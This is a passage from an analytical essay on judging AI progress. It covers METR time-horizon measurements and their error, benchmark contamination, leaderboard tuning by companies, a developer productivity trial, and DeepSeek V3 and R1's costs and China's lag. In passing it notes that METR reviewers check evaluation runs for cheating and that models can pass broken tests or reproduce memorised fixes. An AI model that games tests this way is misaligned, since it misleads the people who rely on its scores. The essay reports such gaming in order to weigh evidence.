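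Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. If the errors in their horizons were equally correlated, the comparison would have an error of about 0.36 doublings. The true error is probably larger, since models agree partly because they all fail long tasks, and METR's method already accounts for task length. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said only that errors are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models. It added that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just below the previous best or 20% above it.

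| Assumed error in the comparison | Bayes factor for the slower trend | Probability of the slower trend | Expected date moves back by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 doublings (independent errors) | 1.15 | 53% | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 doublings | 1.3 | 57% | 5 weeks |
| 0.36 doublings (correlation of 0.73) | 1.65 | 62% | 10 weeks |
| 0.25 doublings | 2.9 | 74% | 4 to 5 months |

A more direct check is to measure the same models again. METR did this with a larger set of tasks for its January 2026 update, and got 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. Starting from 121 minutes, the slower trend predicts 175 minutes for GPT-5 and the faster trend predicts 232, which is closer to the new score. With an error of half a doubling, the Bayes factor is now about 1.15 in favor of the faster trend, and the expected date moves almost three weeks *earlier*.

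The same two models support opposite conclusions, depending on when METR measured them. The measured growth from o3 to GPT-5 changed by a quarter of a doubling between the two measurements, even though most of the tasks were the same. An entirely new set of tasks would probably have changed it more, so a quarter of a doubling looks too small as an estimate of the error, and half a doubling looks about right. In March, METR (2026) revised the January scores after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting that had made success appear to fall more gradually than it did as tasks got longer. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

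Mixing versions of the estimates is worse than using either one. Kwa and colleagues' later paper gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Someone who compared that figure with GPT-5's original 137 minutes would conclude that the horizon was taking about a year to double, and might report a slowdown that came entirely from the choice of sources.

### Errors that do not cancel

Some errors affect only one model, so comparing it with other models does not remove them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. The cause was a handful of machine learning tasks where repeated optimization raises the score, which that model does very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate. Even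 so, one defensible choice about which tasks to count changed a leading model's horizon by three-quarters of a doubling, equivalent to about five months of progress on the slower trend.

The shape of METR's curve has a similar effect. Under the standard curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task, but real models sometimes do. Those few failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35% and usually affected earlier models less. This kind of error can make progress at the latest launch look faster than it was.

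Repeating the same tasks more times would make an AI's score only slightly more precise. METR's standard model implies that, if repeated attempts at a task were independent, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. An eighth attempt at a task therefore usually has the same result as the first seven, so a much more precise score would require new tasks.

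A forecaster should not treat several figures from one evaluation as separate evidence. METR calculates GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons from the same attempts and the same two-parameter curve. The 80% horizon of 25 minutes looked like a second disappointment, but multiplying by a separate Bayes factor for each horizon would count much of the evidence twice.

Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which would distort a comparison between two models of the GPT-4 era. This does not affect the example here, because o3 and GPT-5 are both above that range, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length.

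Waiting is the best way to reduce the effect of noise, because the two trends move further apart over time. After 113 days they differ by only 0.4 doublings, which is less than the error, but after a year they differ by 1.3. A model that landed exactly on the slower trend after a year would give a Bayes factor of about 33, even with an error of half a doubling. By contrast, moving a forecaster from 50% to above 90% would take nine results like GPT-5's in a row, all with independent errors.

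### Scatter between launches

The calculation so far includes only measurement error. Models would still scatter around the trend even if METR could measure them perfectly, because companies differ in skill and each model is better at some things than others. If this scatter is also about half a doubling, the total error in the example is 0.7 doublings and the Bayes factor falls to 1.14.

The size of the update also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was itself above the long-run trend, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). If o3 was partly a lucky result, the next model was bound to look slow beside it. If o3 was instead an early sign of faster progress, a forecaster who had taken it into account would have begun with more than 50% on the faster trend. The comparison could also start from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company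 xAI that scored 109 minutes a few weeks before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 gained a third of a doubling over Grok 4 in under a month, but this is almost no evidence for either trend, because their predictions barely differ over so short an interval.

Large jumps do happen. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, compared with the little over eight that the faster trend predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes being surprised to see 12 hours so early in the year. The forecaster's median for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. The forecaster did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since METR had so few long tasks by then, but still concluded that the original forecast had been too low.

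### What companies choose to release

The calculation treats a model's release date as the date when its abilities first existed, but the company decides when to release a model, and whether to release its strongest one or a cheaper one that more people can use. Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for a month longer than o3. The correct interval for the calculation would then be 83 days, over which the trends predict 121 and 149 minutes, and GPT-5's 137 minutes would slightly favor the faster trend. A one-month difference in testing time, which outsiders generally cannot see, is enough to cancel the whole result.

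Companies also choose what to call a model, so a forecaster who had decided in advance to wait for "GPT-5" was letting OpenAI decide which result to examine. It would be better to pick a date and examine the best model available by then.

### From time horizon to AGI

The five-week shift applies to a milestone in software work, and the date of AGI may depend on something else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that many of METR's tasks are "extremely unrealistic", and METR acknowledges that they differ from real work. A forecaster who thinks AGI has only an even chance of following the horizon trend should halve the shift, to between two and three weeks.

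The milestone could also require more reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates from METR's results that AI needs about two more doublings to succeed 80% of the time at tasks it now completes 50% of the time. This adds 14 months on the slower trend and eight on the faster one, which puts the two dates further apart, so the same 57% moves the average by seven weeks instead of five. Some work would need success rates of 98% or more before anyone automated it, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at that level.

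METR found that, for models up to March 2025, the length of tasks that AI can do fitted a constant doubling time much better than a straight line or a curve with ever-shorter doubling times. But an AGI could arguably do tasks of any length, in which case this length must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's results cannot distinguish between these growth paths, and a single launch is even less likely to do so. METR noted that in the AI Futures timelines model, a well-known forecast of AI progress, changing one assumption about how quickly later doublings get easier moves the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. That shift is much larger than five weeks, so the assumption deserves more of a forecaster's attention than GPT-5's score.

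### The launch that does not come

A forecaster who reconsiders only when a company releases something will miss the evidence from months without a release. The LessWrong forum's reference page on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the same rule to show more generally that if seeing something would support a hypothesis, not seeing it must count against that hypothesis.

Suppose the forecaster who was 90% sure that progress was continuing thinks a leading company has an 80% chance of releasing a clearly better model within six months if progress is continuing, and a 40% chance if it has stalled. A release would double the odds that progress is continuing, raising the forecaster's probability to about 95%. Six months without a release would divide the odds by three, because the chance of no release was 20% if progress is continuing and 60% if it has stalled. That would lower the probability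 to 75%. The forecaster should therefore move about three times as far after six months without a release as after a release. A missing release is easy to overlook, though, because it doesn't make the news on any particular day. Someone who counts the launches and ignores the gaps will become steadily more confident that progress is continuing, even if it has stalled.

However, METR skips some models and publishes results for others late, so a gap in its chart may not mean that the companies released nothing. The forecaster should check for releases before treating the gap as evidence.

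## Why benchmark scores and first impressions disagree

To compare a new model with the trend, a forecaster needs a score measured in the same way as earlier models' scores. That score usually comes weeks after the launch. At launch, people have the benchmark results the company chose to publish, some demonstrations, a price, a name and, within hours, the first users' reactions. Scores and users' reactions can conflict badly. GPT-5's measured time horizon was close to the long-run trend, but many users thought progress had stalled.

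### What arrives on the day, and what arrives later

The roughly 1,000 test runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but METR needs at least a week or two because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The result can still be ready at launch if the company gives METR early access. METR published its o3 results on the day the model came out and also tested GPT-5 before release. Otherwise, the wait has ranged from about two weeks for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 11 weeks for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

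Until then, most scores come from the company selling the model. These companies often report results on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from open-source projects. The SWE-bench team tested the current models itself in February 2026, and Willison (2026) thought the results worth noting in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* just because the companies hadn't reported them.

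A company can make its model look good without falsifying anything by choosing which tests to report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the general ability of 179 models and used it to predict their scores on individual tests. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. Each company could therefore publish accurate scores that made its own model look best.

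### Compared with what?

Users mostly compare a new model with whatever they were using last month. If time horizons double every seven months, a new model's time horizon should be about 22% longer than a two-month-old rival's. The same rate of progress would make it about 18 times as long as a 29-month-old predecessor's. Even METR can't reliably detect a 22% difference, so a user trying out a chatbot is unlikely to notice one.

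Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that critics had forgotten how limited GPT-4 was. METR put the time horizon at nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The article said the smaller second gain might indicate a relative slowdown, but that gain also took less time, 29 months instead of 34. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and about every 6.1 months in the second, a difference too small to mean much.

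GPT-4 also benefited from good timing. According to Obsolete, ChatGPT ran on technology that was nearly a year old when it launched in late 2022. People who switched to GPT-4 a few months later saw well over a year of progress at once. Competition has since pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they finish training them, so users get the same progress in smaller steps.

Ordinary questions have also become too easy to show the differences between good models. Suppose one model answers 95% of a user's questions correctly and another answers 98%. The second makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but a user who asks 20 questions has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes from the weaker model. The difference shows up on harder work. On SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%, but people who don't program had no reason to notice.

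Users do notice tone, as Mowshowitz suggested they had with R1, and there is some experimental evidence that a model can please users more without becoming more capable. Chatbot Arena is a popular website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

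### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge AI after using it for weeks on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomized trial in which METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do tasks that their open-source projects needed anyway. The programmers contributed regularly to these large projects and had worked on them for an average of five years.

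The programmers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

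| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about whether AI was helping. In the recordings, programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

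The slowdown in METR's trial may not apply widely. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 Google engineers spent about 21% less time on a set task when they used AI, though that estimate also had a wide confidence interval. The stronger finding in METR's trial is the programmers' mistaken belief that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is far outside the trial's confidence interval. This is only indirect evidence about launches, because the trial compared AI with no AI, and someone who misjudges that difference might still be able to tell a better model from a worse one.

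### What METR has found since

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and such tasks would have shown a large benefit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially, so the 2025 slowdown should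 not be used to describe current AI.

How much AI speeds people up is less clear, because most of the newer evidence is self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needs one. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

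METR's researchers also disagree about how much AI coding tools increase output. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, argued that under standard economic assumptions this meant the tools had more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

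### Tests the models have seen

Benchmarks avoid self-deception, but a model can score highly because its training data included the questions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. The Google model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

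The same audit found errors that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a capable model that had never seen any of them might not score above around 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but a model that close to the ceiling has little room to improve, so the small gain is weak evidence of a slowdown in AI progress.

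OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, although the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests that accepted incomplete work, but a model could pass others only by guessing unstated requirements or by having seen the answer.

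Companies try to remove test questions from their training data, but they mostly search for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose benchmark problems in different words. They found such examples for every problem in one programming benchmark and for at least 76% of the problems in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

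They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR, mixed with other data at about the rate they had found in real training data. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, which is as large as many of the improvements that companies announce. In their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar tests, which suggests that the models had learned the style of the benchmark more than the underlying skill. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because the untrained model scored close to chance on the comparison test.

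### Tuning for the ranking

A company can also improve its score by submitting many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

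Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good versions had the same margin and their errors were independent, the top scorer would beat the average by roughly 20 points through luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer raises the score further. For example, two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper has several authors from Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is persuasive regardless.

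### Code that passes the tests

Even an uncontaminated test may not measure what people want from the work. SWE-bench marks a solution correct if it passes automated tests, but in a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5.

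Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other parts of the program or not fixing the original problem.

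The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, so the gap may not be a fixed limit on what the models can do. The study is good evidence that SWE-bench overstates how useful a model is, but weak evidence that it overstates how fast models are improving, which also matters for forecasts. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

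### Equal points, unequal progress

Launch announcements usually give gains in percentage points, and a point is worth more at some scores than at others. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, relate a score to ability with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If α is 1, a model that starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty and improves by two units at a time would score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. These four equal improvements in ability add 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points to the score.

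This matters for a comparison that made GPT-5 look bad. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. No model could have repeated the 42-point jump, because only 14 points were left to gain. On the curve, a second improvement as large as the first would have raised the score by only 12 points, to 98%, and mistakes in the test's answer key could make even that impossible.

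Putting many benchmarks on one scale avoids most of this. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60, o3's at 2.51 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, GPT-5 was about three months of progress ahead of o3, which had come out just under four months earlier, and almost two years ahead of GPT-4. The scale treats ability as a single number, so it can hide a model's unusual strength in one kind of work.

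### How much each kind of evidence should count

Launch-day evidence should count for more when a worse model would have been less likely to produce it. A randomized trial of people doing real work would rank near the top, but trials take months. The ranking below is a judgment, and third and fourth place are close.

| Rank | Evidence | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent results on the same tests as earlier models | The company did not choose the tests, and the forecaster can compare the score directly with the trend. One score is still noisy. |
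| 2 | The company's results on new or private tests, with older models alongside | The model is less likely to have seen the problems, but the company chose which results to publish. |
| 3 | Specialists' retries of tasks that earlier models failed | The tasks are hard enough to reveal a difference, and a specialist can check the answer. There are usually only a few. |
| 4 | The company's results on well-known public tests | These cover many tasks, but contamination alone could account for ten points, and scores near the ceiling barely move. |
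| 5 | Rankings based on users' votes | Many people contribute, but they reward answers they like, and companies can enter many versions. |
| 6 | Price | Anyone can check it, but it is evidence about cost more than ability, and it is separate from claims about training costs such as DeepSeek's. |
| 7 | General first impressions | People compare the model with last month's rival on easy questions, and launch faults like GPT-5's can color their view. |
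| 8 | Demonstrations | They prove that the model succeeded once. The company doesn't show the failures. |
| 9 | The name and executives' claims | The company could choose the same words for a weaker model. Obsolete noted that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024. |

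## What DeepSeek R1 showed about China's position

METR's independent results for R1, published in March 2025, and almost two years of later measurements indicate that Chinese developers had gone from well over a year behind the best American models to about half a year behind. Most of that change came with an earlier DeepSeek model that few people outside the field noticed. Before METR published its results, many people had already drawn the stronger conclusion that China had caught up.

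### How DeepSeek built R1

The company released that earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024. V3 is an ordinary language model that answers without reasoning at length first. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word, which saves a great deal of computing.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version further on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first attempt, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples from people. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each math, logic or programming question, a program checked them, and training made answers like the better ones more likely. Its score on AIME, a math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so to make R1,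 DeepSeek added some worked examples and training on general requests.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
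| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The scores below are from DeepSeek's own tests, except o1's, which DeepSeek took from OpenAI's reports. R1 equaled o1 on contest problems, a type it had been trained on, but scored well below it on factual questions. The two tied at fixing real software, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without long reasoning, scored slightly higher than both. DeepSeek said it had done little of the new training on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

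Most people who tried R1 used a free app and never saw these scores. The app displayed the model's reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI hid from users of o1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suspected that this display was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention. Four days after the launch, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, even after the site adjusted for style. R1 was also memorable because a Chinese company had supposedly built it for about six million dollars.

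### What the six million dollars covered

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is for training V3, not R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gets this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The main training used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. Buying them would have cost around $41 million at about $20,000 each, the average price that Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* implied for DeepSeek's reported stock.

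DeepSeek disclosed only in September 2025 that the extra training for R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's computing. A subheading in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave roughly this amount as the cost of making R1, though the article explained that it came on top of the $6 million for V3.

DeepSeek's claim about how much computing it used to train V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and amount of training text and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This only partly confirms the figure, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek used.

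The more serious mistake was in what people compared V3's cost with. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each. Others compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion. If so, its total spending was not vastly different from that of an American AI company.

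### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei argued that a saving of this size was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was up to a year older than V3, so by the end of 2024 an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. V3 was also weaker, and he estimated that an American company could have matched it with half the computing it had spent on its own model. Together, these two factors would make V3 up to about eight times cheaper to train without any breakthrough.

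An eightfold saving would bring a $30 million model down to $3.8 million, so V3's $5.6 million was a little above the trend. V3 falls below the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. Amodei declined to give the exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

The fourfold rate was also a guess. In 2020, Amodei's team had estimated 1.68-fold a year, and he thought progress had sped up since then. The older estimate also left out hardware improvements. At the older rate, the expected saving would be only 3.4-fold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million, which it probably did. The argument therefore depends on costs having fallen about as fast as Amodei thought.

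*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024, and found a much larger saving. Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better. A fourfold annual decline would explain less than a twofold saving over the five months between them. Most of the difference probably comes from the models' designs, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every word, 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3 was therefore far more efficient than the best-known open model, but it is much less clear whether it was ahead of the American companies that kept their methods secret.

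Amodei had reasons to want this conclusion. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter controls on chip exports to China a few weeks earlier. He wrote his essay to rebut the many people who took V3's low cost as proof that the controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argued that V3 showed controls could not completely stop a country from building models close to the best. Amodei answered that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, not tens of thousands. DeepSeek's chief executive lent him some support, saying that money had "never been the problem" but that the chip bans were.

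His essay also passed over R1-Zero and treated R1 as essentially a copy of what OpenAI had done with o1. That may be an accurate description of R1's abilities, but OpenAI had not published its method, and DeepSeek showed everyone else that a fairly simple method worked.

Amodei's estimate of China's position is easier to check than his account of costs. He wrote that V3 was close to American models "7-10 months older". METR, which does not sell models, soon published a similar figure.

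### What METR measured

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* gave V3 a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes, about the same as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024. METR concluded that the best open models (those anyone can download) were about six months behind the best models overall, down from a much larger gap. It also checked whether V3 had memorized a well-known science test. This was unlikely, because V3 did about as well on reworded questions as on the originals, and better on 18 unpublished ones.

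R1 barely improved on V3's time horizon. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, R1's horizon was 35 minutes and V3's was 33 on the same tasks. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and much worse than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR estimated the lag at seven months. On a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 needed 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did in one.

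METR was surprised that long reasoning had added so little. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had trained R1 on contest problems, while METR's tasks require a model to use tools, notice mistakes and recover from them. Another is that V3 already had some of R1's reasoning ability, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to train it.

By METR's measure, the lag was about the same after a launch that hardly anyone noticed as after R1, which sent Nvidia's share price tumbling. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because METR counted the seven months back from its March report, and R1 had come out only 4.3 months after o1-preview.

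In June 2025 METR retested the models and estimated time horizons of 18 minutes for V3, 27 for R1 and 31 for an updated R1 released in May. V3 matched a model released six months earlier, R1 fell between models released three and four months earlier, and the updated R1 slightly beat one released seven months earlier. The lag may have shrunk briefly in January, but R1's confidence interval of 14 to 51 minutes is too wide to tell.

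The June estimates can also be used to calculate how much each release should have changed beliefs about the lag. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which had a horizon of five minutes, about the same as GPT-4, released 18 months earlier. A forecaster could reasonably have expected DeepSeek to be 18 months behind too. The table compares two possible lags for each release. The prediction for each lag is the horizon of the best model METR had measured that many months earlier. The calculation assumes a total error of 0.7 doublings, including scatter between models.

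| Release | Longer lag | Shorter lag | Measured horizon | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 18 months: 5 minutes | 6 months: 18 minutes | 18 minutes | About 25 for 6 months |
| R1, January 2025 | 6 months: 18 minutes | No lag: 39 minutes | 27 minutes | About 1 |
| Updated R1, May 2025 | 6 months: 29 minutes | No lag: 92 minutes | 31 minutes | About 12 for 6 months |

V3 was strong evidence that the lag had shrunk. R1's horizon was almost exactly halfway between the predictions for a six-month lag and for no lag, so it favored neither. The updated R1 was much more informative because OpenAI had released o3 in the meantime, which moved the two predictions further apart.

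These factors are rough. Six months fits V3 well partly because it was chosen with METR's result for V3 in mind. A forecaster who had chosen 12 months as the alternative before seeing that result would have got a factor of about 7. METR also spent only about a day adapting its software to each Chinese model, less than it had spent on some others. If this lowered the updated R1's measured horizon by half a doubling, the last factor falls from 12 to about 2. The case against parity in 2025 therefore needs support from other tests.

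### How far each belief should have moved

Beliefs about China's lag should have changed a lot over the winter, mostly because of V3. A forecaster who thought lags of 18 months and six months equally likely should have been about 96% sure of the shorter one after V3. R1 then added little. Most officials had missed V3, so the large change of mind that R1 prompted in January was overdue. They should have concluded that China was about half a year behind. DeepSeek's scores gave some reason to consider parity, but the company reported them itself, they covered the kinds of problems R1 had been trained on most, and they compared R1 with a model that OpenAI was about to replace with o3, which it had announced a month before R1 came out.

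Beliefs about the cost of AI should have changed less, because anyone who knew how quickly costs were falling had reason to expect someone to release a model like V3. METR found that R1 cost 5 to 28 times less to use than earlier models of similar ability, depending on who hosted it. But someone who thought that competing required hundreds of millions of dollars per model should have revised that belief substantially. Amodei accepted that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings. He argued that cheaper training would not reduce spending, because companies would use the savings to train better models.

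R1 was most informative about the spread of reasoning methods. Little more than four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, DeepSeek had built a comparable one, published the method and let anyone download the model. It also used R1's answers to teach smaller models to reason. R1's additional training was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on this kind of training might have drawn on R1 "one way or another". A forecaster who had expected OpenAI to keep its method to itself for years should have largely abandoned that view.

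It was less certain how independently DeepSeek had done this. According to media reports, OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying the models' reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers those models had written. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' replications showed it was probably unnecessary. The dispute matters for China's position because a company that learns from a rival's answers can stay close behind the rival without being able to overtake it.

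R1 should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It did not surpass the best existing models, and METR thought it was probably too weak at AI research to speed up progress much. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change this forecast, which already assumed falling costs. The case for a slightly earlier date is that more companies could now work on reasoning and that R1-Zero had shown how easily the method worked. But o1 had already shown that reasoning training was effective, and DeepSeek mainly let more people use it.

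### The lag through late 2026

China's lag did not stay near zero after January 2025, which suggests that China had not drawn level. But the lag also didn't grow back toward 18 months, as it should have if R1 had been a fluke.

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. That November, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

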